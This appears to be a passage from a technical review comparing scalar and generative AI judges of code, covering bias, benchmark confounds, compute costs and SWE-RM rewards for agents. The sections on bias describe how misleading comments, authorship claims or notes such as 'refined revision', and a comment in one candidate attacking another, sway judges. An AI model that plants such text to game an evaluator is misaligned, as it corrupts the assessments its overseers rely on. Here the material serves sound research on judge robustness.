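The version of CodeJudgeBench published at the ACL conference in July 2026 adds tests with changed variable names and misleading comments. Jiang and colleagues report that all the models were sensitive to these changes as well as to the order of the candidates.

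*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges respond to edits such as longer variable names, a comment declaring the code correct, or a claim that an expert wrote it, in five programming languages. All three tended to make judges too favourable. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 26.7 points, and larger models weren't reliably more robust. Asking a judge to write test cases before scoring didn't solve the problem. The judge only wrote the tests, and a test reveals a fault only when someone runs it or works through it correctly.

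Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added notes about the programs to the prompt without changing the programs. They tested three judges (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and an unspecified GPT model) on pairs from CodeJudgeBench. Each note favoured or singled out the first answer, for example by calling it a refined revision and the second a draft. The table shows the two Qwen models' accuracy on program pairs. The last two columns are computed from the others.

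| Judge and note about the first answer | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average accuracy | First answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 58 |
| "Confident" tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 92 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 85 |
| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 46 |
| "Confident" tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 55 |
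| Refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 56 |
| Long and detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 39 |

Average accuracy hardly changes, even when a one-sentence note makes Qwen2.5-Coder-3B choose the first answer 92% of the time. This judge was close to guessing even without the note, so there was little judgement to override. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and the note affected it less, though its figures cover only the 49% of program pairs on which it gave a readable verdict.

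Swapping the order of the programs and averaging the results therefore makes the average fairer without removing the bias. The judge's individual choices may still depend mostly on the label. A developer who needs to choose one program should check whether the judge picks the same one in both orders.

The GPT model was also sensitive to the notes, but Zhao and colleagues reported its accuracy only for pairs with the correct answer first. Calling that answer refined raised the model's accuracy on programs from 80.0% to 89.2%, while calling it long and detailed lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A note praising the correct answer will raise accuracy if it sways the judge, so the higher figure isn't a sign of better judgement. The notes had the most effect on difficult pairs. On repairs, the "refined" note raised accuracy from 65.8% to 84.4% on hard pairs but only from 97.3% to 97.5% on easy ones.

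Running the same prompt twice doesn't expose this kind of error. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same answer both times for 59% of program pairs. The "confident" note raised that to 86% without making the answers more accurate.

### Adding evidence from tests

For reranking in general, written judgements have no clear advantage over scalar scores. JETTS, a 2025 benchmark by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, tested ten generative judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, code and instruction following. The judges were competitive with scalar reward models at reranking complete answers, but their critiques did little to help the models that wrote the answers improve them.

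Combining a judge with tests has produced larger gains. In the R2E-Gym experiment on repository repairs, tests alone or a model judge alone achieved about two thirds of what perfect selection would have, and using both achieved 79%. The judge can rank repairs that score equally on the tests, and the tests can rule out a repair that looks correct but fails.

*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes earlier combinations of execution and judges as "coupled", meaning that a verifier reads execution results, as in LEVER, or a model rewrites its code after a test fails. R2E-Gym is an exception because it gets separate scores from tests and a judge, then combines them. Separate scores let a developer see when the tests and the judge disagree.

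### When to show candidates together

Seeing several candidates together helps most when they are similar and the judge can work out which difference matters. For example, the different starting values in A and B suggest a list of negative numbers as a test. The benefit should be smaller for programs that use unrelated methods, because there are fewer corresponding lines to compare.

Showing the judge several candidates in one prompt adds bias when it can't tell which program is correct and falls back on order, labels or style. It also lets one candidate affect the judgement of another. In a pairwise or listwise prompt, a comment in program B claiming that solutions like program A are too slow could lower A's chances. That comment couldn't affect A's score if the judge rated each program separately, though a comment in B praising B can still raise B's own score.

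Given these strengths, a developer can use both methods by scoring all the candidates separately, preferably with continuous scores, and then comparing the best few in both orders, with author names and other labels removed. If the judge's choice changes with the order, running both programs on an input where their outputs differ is more useful than asking for another judgment. The list −3, −1, −2 is one such input for A and B.

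## Separating architecture from base model, training data and compute

Indraneil Paul and Iryna Gurevych co-wrote both *Themis* and *Aletheia*, but the two papers favour different kinds of judge. In *Themis*, Paul and colleagues conclude that scalar reward models are well suited to scoring code without a reference solution. They also find that generative judges gain little from writing out their reasoning when they score one program at a time. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that code judges need richer, generative approaches, because superficial edits easily mislead models that only predict a number.

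Both claims could be true, since the two papers test different tasks. Themis-CodeRewardBench covers five qualities in eight languages, and much of its code comes from real projects. The Aletheia test sets cover only correctness, on contest problems in three languages, and the judge usually receives several programs together. Neither paper shows that the judge's design causes the difference.

### Testing the case for generative judges

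Venkatkrishna and colleagues criticize encoder-only regression models, which predict a number from code but can't generate text. Themis-RM and CodeScaler both start from Qwen3, which can generate text, so evidence against encoder-only models may not apply to them. The main Aletheia experiments don't settle whether it does, because they compare ways of training generative judges.

Paul and colleagues provide a better test in *Themis*, where they ran scalar models on pairs from Aletheia's adversarial test set. Averaged over the three languages, Themis-RM scored 77.8% with 14 billion parameters and 82.2% with 32 billion. The 14-billion-parameter Aletheia judge trained with the full recipe scored 83.7% on lists of two to five programs, a harder task because random guessing scores only 32%. At equal size, the generative judge therefore did better on misleading code.

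Training could still explain the 6-point gap between the two designs. The Aletheia judge was trained on programs written by the same models that wrote the programs in the adversarial set, and Themis-RM was not. Within each design, changes in training also shifted accuracy by more than 6 points. The general-purpose Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters scored 57.1% on the adversarial pairs, and CodeScaler, the same model after further training on code, scored 73.5%. Among the 14-billion-parameter Aletheia judges, switching from the full recipe to DPO lowered accuracy by 12.6 points.

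Scalar models appear to do better on RunBugRun. A 7-billion-parameter Aletheia judge scored 73.2% with a single attempt, while the scalar AceCodeRM-7B scored 80.7% on the RunBugRun pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench. The two tests may not use the same pairs, so the comparison is rough.

### What the Themis ranking mixes

The ranking on Themis-CodeRewardBench compares finished models from many developers. Several of them start from Qwen3, which allows a comparison of judges with the same base model. The table shows their overall preference accuracy in per cent.

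| Base model | Themis-RM | CodeScaler | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.4 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 41.1 (R3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 43.2 (R3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.2 | – | – | 45.4 (R3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | – | – | 71.7 (Nemotron-GenRM) |

The three scalar models built on Qwen3-8B differ by almost 11 points. They share a base model and a type of output layer, so most of that difference must come from training. The two families of generative judge differ by even more, but they also differ in size, training data and how the test obtains their scores. R3 writes its ratings as text, so ties probably lower its accuracy, while Nemotron-GenRM's method uses token probabilities.

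The strongest evidence for scalar models in this ranking comes from comparing Skywork-Reward-V2 with Nemotron-GenRM. Both are general-purpose judges, and coarse text ratings shouldn't be a problem for either. Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model, leads by 8 points with a quarter of the parameters. But the models learned from different data, and one pair isn't enough to establish how the two designs compare in general. The ranking also includes only a few generative judges and none of the Aletheia judges.

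Neither training on code nor a larger size guarantees a better code judge. The ranking includes InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scores 71.7%, and two variants whose names indicate 100,000 training examples of code or of mathematics. The code variant scores 70.5% and the mathematics variant 70.3%. Paul and colleagues report that larger models judge correctness better in every family except AceCodeRM, whose accuracy falls from 82.5% with 7 billion parameters to 73.7% with 32 billion.

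Themis-RM's criteria prompts also raise its score. These prompts are part of its input and training, not of the scalar design, so a generative judge could use them too.

#### Familiar sources

Themis-RM's largest advantage may be that its training data resembles the test data. Paul and colleagues trained it on commits from the same mining process as the test commits, and on the training splits of three datasets that also supply test pairs: RunBugRun, ECCO and Pie4Perf. ECCO and Pie4Perf contain slower and faster solutions to the same contest problems. Even if the training splits don't overlap with the test, Themis-RM was still trained on similar programs with similar labels.

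These sources supply 6,744 of the 8,866 test pairs, or 76%. The next table shows each model's accuracy (%) on these pairs and on the rest, using the published scores for each subset.

| Model | All pairs | Sources shared with Themis-RM's training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| Athene-70B | 81.2 | 78.6 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 80.0 | 77.4 | 88.1 |
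| CodeScaler-8B | 79.1 | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| Nemotron-GenRM-32B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 86.8 |

Themis-RM-8B leads CodeScaler-8B by 12.6 points on the shared sources and 4.4 points on the other sources. Nemotron-GenRM trails CodeScaler-8B by 9.3 points on the shared sources but only 1.5 points on the other sources. The gap between the generative judge and the general scalar models also nearly disappears on the other sources.

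Familiarity is only part of the explanation, because the other sources are also easier. HumanEvalPack and DebugEval supply 1,352 of their 2,122 pairs, and most strong judges get nearly all of those right. Over half of Themis-RM-8B's remaining lead over CodeScaler comes from 173 security pairs in which language models repaired vulnerable code. Themis-RM's training data included about 39,000 security pairs with synthetic repairs, so even those 173 pairs may have been fairly familiar to the model.

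The order reverses on RewardBench 2, where Paul and colleagues report that CodeScaler leads Themis-RM by about 11 or 12 points at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both families are scalar and use Qwen3, so differences in training can put either one more than 10 points ahead, depending on the test.

### Scores that may reflect loading faults

Some scores in the ranking are so low that a technical fault is a plausible explanation. Of the three models based on Gemma-2-27B, LDL-Reward scores 75.57%, but Skywork-Reward-Gemma and QRM-Gemma score 54.16% and 52.48%, close to guessing.

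Skywork-Reward-Gemma does much better elsewhere. Skywork reports in the model's documentation that it scores 98.1% on RewardBench's reasoning category, which contains code pairs from HumanEvalPack. In the Themis ranking it gets only 68.3% on HumanEvalPack, less than a model with 1.8 billion parameters. On long answers, Huang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma, which fails on the Themis test, scored slightly higher than LDL-Reward (69.9% against 68.4%).

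One possible cause is the attention code, which computes how each token draws on the tokens before it. Standard libraries offer several versions that should give nearly the same results, but Skywork warns that the default version may significantly degrade this model and tells users to choose "flash attention" or "eager" instead. The same fault could affect both low scores, because Dorka built QRM-Gemma on Skywork-Reward-Gemma. Dorka's example code also selects flash attention.

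Users have run into this problem. In *flash_attention_2*, a thread on QRM-Gemma's discussion page, sanderland reported a "huge regression" without that setting. A second bug came to light in the same thread. The model's code was removing the token that marks the start of the input, and one answer's score rose from 4.24 to 5.19 after Dorka fixed this. In *Interpretation of scores*, a discussion of an earlier version of the Skywork model, a user got 1.1 for an answer with flash attention and −21.1 for the same answer without it.

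Flash attention may not always be safe either. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, lysandre attributed most problems with Gemma 2 to the use of either flash attention or the standard default, and proposed eager as the new default. Eager is the only version both Skywork and lysandre recommend.

None of this proves that a loading fault caused the two low scores, but rerunning both models with the eager version would be a simple check. Skywork also publishes an example with two answers that should score 0.5625 and −8.5, so a tester can confirm that the model works before a long evaluation. Until someone reruns the models, the two scores are poor evidence about Gemma, scalar models or custom heads.

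AceCodeRM has a similar anomaly. On the Themis project's web page, Paul and colleagues list its RewardBench accuracy as 22.74% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 23.58% for the larger one. RewardBench has two answers per question, so both versions chose the worse answer more than three times out of four. Reversed scores or wrongly formatted input could cause this. Both versions score above 63% on RewardBench 2, so any fault may be limited to a single test. But AceCodeRM-32B also scores below 50% on memory efficiency, readability and security in Themis-CodeRewardBench, so those results are worth checking too.

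### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Huang and colleagues created 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by answer length and trained both scalar and generative judges on each group. The scalar judges did about equally well on long answers whichever group they had trained on. The generative judges tended to do better after training on longer answers, and their accuracy depended much more on the base model, with Qwen well ahead of Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar judges generalise better from the same data.

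The test covers questions, retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics, but no code. Mathematics is probably the closest to judging whether a program is correct, and there the paper reports that scalar models reach only about 70%, while generative ones exceed 90%. The individual scores show a less sharp contrast. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeds 90%, the other generative models in the main ranking score between 70% and 80%, and a scalar Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scores 78.7%. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

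A further experiment inserted errors at different positions in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o found fewer errors as answers grew longer and missed more in the middle than at either end. A scalar Skywork model with 8 billion parameters was less sensitive to length but detected errors near the end more easily. If the same held for code, a scalar judge might miss a wrong starting value near the top of a long file, as in candidate B. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so the differences may be specific to these two models and not due to their designs.

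Other comparisons from earlier sections hold some of the same factors fixed. The next table shows what each one held fixed and whether it tested code.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What differed | Code tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Training pairs | Scalar or generative judge | No |
| Bradley–Terry and immediate yes-or-no judges in *RLBFF* | Prompts and answers used in training | Labels, training loss and reading of the score | Yes, but on small sets |
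| Versions of URM | Starting model and rated answers | One number or a distribution for each attribute | Not separately |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 and CodeScaler | Scalar design and Qwen3-8B base | Further training on code | Yes |
| Four 14-billion-parameter judges on CodeJudgeBench | Starting model and written verdicts | Further training | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B judges in the Themis ranking | Base model | Training data, design and reading of the score | Yes |

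For code, the *RLBFF* comparison comes closest to separating architecture from the other factors. However, its reasoning judge had less than half the parameters of the one that scores without reasoning first, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The CodeScaler and CodeJudgeBench comparisons keep the design fixed and show that training has large effects. The comparisons in the first two rows of the table vary the design but either omit code or also change the labels. No comparison in the table changes only the design and tests the result on a large set of programs.

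Paul and colleagues have released the 354,010 code pairs and 110,598 general pairs that they used for Themis-RM. Another team could train a generative judge on the same pairs, starting from Qwen3-8B, and compare it with Themis-RM-8B. This would remove the differences in base model and data, but the difference in compute would remain.

### Counting the compute

The extra cost of written judgements depends on how many candidates there are and how the judge compares them.

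Suppose the task and instructions take *q* tokens, each program takes *c* tokens and each written judgement takes *g* tokens. For *N* candidates, a scalar judge processes

*N*(*q* + *c*) tokens.

A reasoning judge that scores them one at a time processes *N*(*q* + *c* + *g*). One that compares every pair in both orders runs *N*(*N* − 1) times, for a total of

*N*(*N* − 1)(*q* + 2*c* + *g*).

A judge that reads the whole list at once processes only *q* + *Nc* + *g*. The table gives the counts for eight candidates with *q* = 500, *c* = 250 and *g* = 4,000.

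| Method | Runs of the judge | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar or custom head | 8 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Immediate Yes or No | 8 | 6,000 | 8 |
| Scalar with five separate criteria prompts | 40 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Reasoning about each program | 8 | 6,000 | 32,000 |
| Reasoning about each program, eight samples | 64 | 48,000 | 256,000 |
| Reasoning, knockout in both orders | 14 | 14,000 | 56,000 |
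| Reasoning, all pairs in both orders | 56 | 56,000 | 224,000 |
| Reasoning about the whole list | 1 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

A judge that immediately answers yes or no uses practically the same number of tokens as a scalar judge. Reasoning about each program separately takes 38,000 tokens in total, 6.3 times as many as scalar scoring. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes about 47 times as many as scalar scoring. Reasoning about the whole list at once takes only slightly more tokens than scalar scoring, because the judge reads the task once and writes one analysis. That analysis would probably need to be longer for eight programs than for one. If it were 16,000 tokens long, the judge would use about three times as many tokens in total as the scalar judge.

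Software that stores and reuses the processed task can reduce the compute spent on reading, especially for repeated samples, but writing each new analysis still takes compute.

#### From tokens to operations

Token counts are comparable only between models of similar size. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. If *T* is the total number of tokens read and written, their formulas combine to approximately

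*L*[(8*d*² + 4*dm*)*T* + 2*dT*²] + 2*dVT*(out).

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of each token's vector, *m* the size of the larger vectors used inside each layer, *V* the number of possible tokens and *T*(out) the number of tokens written. A scalar judge returns one number, so the last term almost vanishes. For short inputs, the *T*² term is also fairly small, so the compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

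In the example, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasons about each program therefore uses about as many FLOPs as a 50-billion-parameter scalar judge. Comparing two 8-billion-parameter models matches their size but gives the generative one six times the compute. Comparing at equal compute would allow a much larger scalar model. The first comparison is reasonable when memory is limited, and the second when compute is.

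Two judges that use the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time to run. A GPU can process all the tokens of an input in parallel, but a language model normally has to generate its output one token at a time.

#### The 76-fold difference

Montgomery and colleagues compared the compute used by a scalar judge with 1.5 billion parameters and a generative judge, Heimdall, with 32 billion on difficult mathematics problems. Checking 32 solutions to one problem took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs with the scalar judge and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ with Heimdall, about 76 times as many.

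Most of that 76-fold difference in FLOPs comes from model size. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters, and the additional tokens account for the remaining factor of between three and four.

The relative difference in compute also shrinks once generating the solutions is included. Generating the 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the complete process took about 2.04 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the scalar judge and 5.1 × 10¹⁶ with Heimdall, 2.5 times as many. With the larger compute budget, a developer could instead generate about 80 solutions and check them all with the scalar judge.

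Montgomery and colleagues found that the scalar approach was often the better use of the total compute budget. It was ahead by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the best generative setup overtook it because generating more solutions brought diminishing returns.

On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, however, the best method combined the scalar judge's scores with the number of solutions that reached each answer. It was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for choosing the most common answer and 60.8% for choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions.

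Applying this method to code isn't straightforward. Software can compare the final answers of mathematics solutions, but two correct programs can have completely different text. A developer would have to run the programs and group those with the same outputs, as LEVER does. This takes extra compute and doesn't work for code that can't run on its own. The result is good evidence that using less compute for judging can leave more for generating candidates, but it doesn't show that scalar judges are better for code.

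#### Training costs

Training compute can also differ when everything else appears to match. The 14-billion-parameter judges that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained all took the same number of steps, but the full recipe used about five times as much compute as DPO. A scalar judge would probably use less than DPO, since its training requires no generated judgements. Comparing methods at equal steps shows how much each learns per step, but a developer with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal total compute.

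### A protocol for a fair comparison

An experiment designed to isolate the effect of the judge's design could follow these steps.

1. **Use the same starting weights.** Train a scalar judge, an immediate yes-or-no judge and a reasoning judge from one model. Repeat this with a second model, one of the two already trained to reason and the other not, because a model that already reasons well gives the generative judge a head start.

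2. **Use the same pairs and criteria.** All three judges can learn from preference pairs. For the yes-or-no judge, the Bradley–Terry loss can use the difference in log probabilities between Yes and No as the score. The reasoning judge can earn a reward when its scores put the two programs in the right order. A custom head needs ratings, such as the share of tests passed, so it belongs in a separate comparison in which the scalar judge learns from those ratings too.

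3. **Keep entire sources out of training.** Splitting by problem prevents direct overlap, but a judge can still learn the habits of a dataset. The test should include real commits and nearly correct programs from sources that none of the judges trained on, with results for each source.

4. **Check that every model loads correctly.** Before the full test, reproduce published example scores and run a few obvious pairs. Record the software version, attention setting, input format and length limit. A result near or below chance on an easy set is a reason to stop and investigate.

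5. **Separate the design from the way it reads candidates.** First have every judge score one program at a time. Then test pairwise and listwise judging as separate conditions, with the candidates in different orders. Otherwise, the benefit of seeing two programs together could look like a benefit of written reasoning.

6. **Read generative scores in more than one way.** Report written ratings and token-probability scores from the same outputs, along with the share of ties and unreadable answers. This shows how much accuracy the reading method costs.

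7. **Compare at several budgets.** Give each design the same total training cost and the same effort in choosing settings such as the learning rate. When testing, report tokens read, tokens written, FLOPs and time on the same hardware. Allow the scalar judge to spend its savings on a larger model or more candidates.

8. **Repeat the training and use enough test pairs.** At least three runs per design would give some idea of random variation. If exactly one of two judges is right on 10% of pairs, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 2,000 independent pairs. The intervals should treat each task as a group.

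A smaller team could start by training three judges from Qwen3-8B on a subset of the released Themis pairs. It could test them on DebugEval, the partly correct MBPP programs, and new commits mined by a different process. If the reasoning judge still trailed the scalar one when given token-probability scores and a larger compute budget, that would be much better evidence for Paul and colleagues' conclusion than the current ranking.

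## From test accuracy to selection and training

Preference accuracy counts every pair equally, but a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring program needs that program to be correct. Suppose a judge scores 40 programs, 10 correct and 30 faulty. It ranks one faulty program first, then the 10 correct ones, then the other 29 faulty ones. Of the 300 pairs of a correct and a faulty program (10 × 30), the judge gets 290 right, an accuracy of 96.7%, but the developer keeps a faulty program.

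Longer lists give a judge more chances to make this mistake. Suppose it has an independent 1% chance of ranking each faulty program above all the correct ones, and otherwise ranks it below them. It then gets 99% of pairs right. With 3 faulty programs in the list, it chooses a wrong one 3% of the time, but with 30 it chooses a wrong one 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

### Reranking 40 programs

Paul and colleagues tested scalar reward models on lists of this length. They took problems from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with tests, and used several open-weight language models to generate 40 solutions per problem in each of C++, Java and Python. They then ran the solutions to determine which were correct.

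The first measure, Hits@10, concerns how well a judge retrieves completely correct programs in its top ten. Hits@10 normally means the share of problems with at least one correct program among the ten highest-scoring, but this description would also fit the average share of correct programs among the ten.

The second measure, *rank correlation*, compares the judge's whole order with the order given by the tests. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A common version, Spearman's, is

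ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a program's two ranks and *n* is the number of programs. If a judge moves the worst of 40 programs to the top and orders the rest perfectly, ρ is 0.85, although its first choice is the worst possible. If it puts the best program first and orders the other 39 at random, ρ averages only 0.07. Rank correlation is therefore a poor guide to best-of-N selection.

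The table gives the range of results across the three languages. It includes accuracy on RunBugRun because that dataset's pairs come from contest submissions, the closest match to the programs in the lists.

| Judge | All preference pairs (%) | RunBugRun pairs (%) | Hits@10 (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8 | 92.0 | 97–99 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8 | 89.5 | 95–96 | 0.44 |
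| CodeScaler-8B | 79.1 | 85.6 | 95–96 | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 80.0 | 84.9 | 90–91 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-1.7B | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83–85 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Nemotron-70B | 78.4 | 88.1 | 72–79 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Athene-8B | 76.6 | 78.5 | 34–35 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Athene-70B | 81.2 | 85.0 | 25–29 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 71.1 | 80.7 | 32–35 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 63.0 | 70.6 | 19–22 | 0.03 to 0.34 |

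Athene-70B has a higher overall preference accuracy than CodeScaler-8B (81.19% against 79.12%), but its Hits@10 is about 70 points lower. Preference accuracy also covers qualities such as readability and security, but the two models are within a point of each other on RunBugRun, so this wider scope doesn't explain the gap.

A single overrated program can't explain Athene's result, because under the normal definition a judge misses only if ten faulty programs outscore every correct one. Athene's scores are close to chance. Themis-RM-32B puts a correct program in its top ten for almost every problem, so nearly every list contains one, and ten programs drawn at random from 40 would include any given correct program a quarter of the time. The other possible definition gives a similar figure, because Themis-RM-32B could fill its top ten with correct programs only if about a quarter of the list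 were correct. AceCodeRM-32B scores below the chance level in all three languages.

Results this low could come from a real weakness in the judges. Most of the preference pairs contain human-written code, and a judge may handle that well but misjudge programs written by language models. The low results could also come from a loading or formatting fault. AceCodeRM is the more suspicious case, because Zhu and colleagues found it almost level with Skywork at best-of-8 selection, whereas here the two are more than 50 points apart. The large gap between Athene and CodeScaler is a good reason to test judges on long lists, but a second run is needed before attributing the gap to Athene itself.

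The comparison includes no generative judge, so it can't show whether scalar judges rerank code better than generative ones. On Aletheia's adversarial pairs, every general-purpose judge in this comparison scored below 64%, while Themis-RM and CodeScaler models with at least 4 billion parameters scored about 69% or more.

### SWE-RM reads an agent's whole run

A programming agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before it submits a repair. SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, judges the record of these steps together with the final repair. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token.

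SWE-RM computes its score from the probabilities of the tokens YES and NO, without writing any analysis first. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss on the one-word answer, with labels from the tasks' tests.

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder agents and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable. They dropped tasks that no run had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or incomplete descriptions. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes fair tasks that were too hard.

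Before building the final model, the team compared two smaller-scale judges that were about equally good at selection, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the team used the judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The team then compared the judges on AUC and calibration to try to explain the difference.

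### Discrimination and calibration

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose three runs solve a task and three fail. One judge gives the successful runs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the failed ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It orders all nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Another judge gives the successful runs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 and the failed ones 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. It orders only five of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.56. Both judges score a successful run highest, so they get the same best-of-6 result.

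*Calibration* is the match between scores and actual success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, 70% of the runs it scores 0.7 succeed. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch, so lower is better. Runs are sorted into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its success rate, weighted by the number of runs in the bin. For example, suppose one bin has 60 runs with an average score of 0.9, and 42 of them succeed, a gap of 0.2. The other bin has 40 runs with an average score of 0.2, and 4 of them succeed, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

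Good calibration doesn't require good discrimination. If half of all runs succeed, a judge that gives every run 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is useless for selection. Halving all of a judge's scores can make its calibration much worse without changing its AUC or which runs it ranks highest.

The two judges from the early experiment differed on both measures, but the appendix by Shum and colleagues shows that their training data also differed.

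| | Judge that trained the agent well | Judge that made training collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection (points) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed runs in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that produced the runs | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude |
| Sources of tasks | Several | One |

The experiment shows that judges with similar selection results can give very different rewards, but not that AUC or ECE caused the collapse. For instance, the second judge may have done badly because it had seen only Claude's runs, while the agent in training was a Qwen model.

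The mathematical argument for calibration also applies only partly to the training that Shum and colleagues ran. They derive the effect of miscalibration for the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where each run's score directly multiplies the push towards repeating that run, so an inflated score has too much influence. But they trained with GSPO, which, like GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of runs. After rescaling, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same effect as scores of 0.4 and 0.2. If the score is the whole reward, a calibration error that shifts or stretches all the scores for a task therefore does no harm, but errors that change the relative spacing of the scores still matter.

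AUC has a similar limitation. Shum and colleagues computed it over 32 runs of each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so at most one pair in 500 compares two runs of the same task. A judge can get a high AUC mainly by giving higher scores to runs of easy tasks. This doesn't help with best-of-N selection or GSPO, which both compare runs within a task. Computing AUC separately for each task and then averaging would better match both uses.

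### What SWE-RM improves

The next table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after choosing one of 32 runs. Agentless and one DeepSWE method rank repairs with tests that a language model wrote. SWE-Gym and the other DeepSWE method use a model judge.

| Selection method | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 37.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
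| Agentless tests | 42.4 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE tests | 44.2 | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym judge | 41.6 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE judge | 44.6 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 48.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

SWE-RM adds 7.6 to 11.6 points to the score of a single run. The other methods help the weakest agent but do little for the strongest, and three of the four slightly lower Qwen3-Coder-Max's score.

On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's runs, SWE-RM's choices solve 10.8 percentage points more tasks than the SWE-Gym judge's, although their AUCs are nearly the same (0.783 and 0.776). Two judges can therefore match on either AUC or selection and still differ on the other.

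Part of SWE-RM's advantage is that it can score long runs. A judge can't select a run that exceeds its context window, however accurately it scores the others. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the limit for the SWE-Gym judge, only 12.5% of runs fit, and selection reached 67.4%. At 64,000 tokens, 88.3% fit and selection reached 70.6%. At 256,000, all of them fit and selection reached 74.4%.

Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues explain that more candidates mean more unfamiliar runs, and that one wrongly high score is enough to spoil the choice, much as in the example of 40 programs. ECE fell from 0.481 after training on 500 runs to 0.067 after 100,000, though not at every step in between.

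Calibration made little difference to selection. Changing the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8 raised ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs from 0.121 to 0.541, but lowered the share of tasks solved after selection only from 71.0% to 70.6%, a difference of two tasks. The best selection result, 71.8%, came from a judge with an ECE of 0.299.

#### Reinforcement learning

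For training, the team added SWE-RM's score *s*, between 0 and 1, to a fixed reward:

- 1 + *s* if the repair passes the tests
- *s* if the agent finishes but the repair fails
- −0.5 + *s* if the agent doesn't finish.

A repair that passes gets at least 1 and one that fails gets at most 1, so the judge can't rank a failing repair above a passing one. It only separates runs with the same test result and, in some cases, ranks a promising unfinished run above a poor finished one.

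This combination raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.8% with tests alone to 54.8%, or 15 more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks, including results for a poorly calibrated judge with similar selection performance.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
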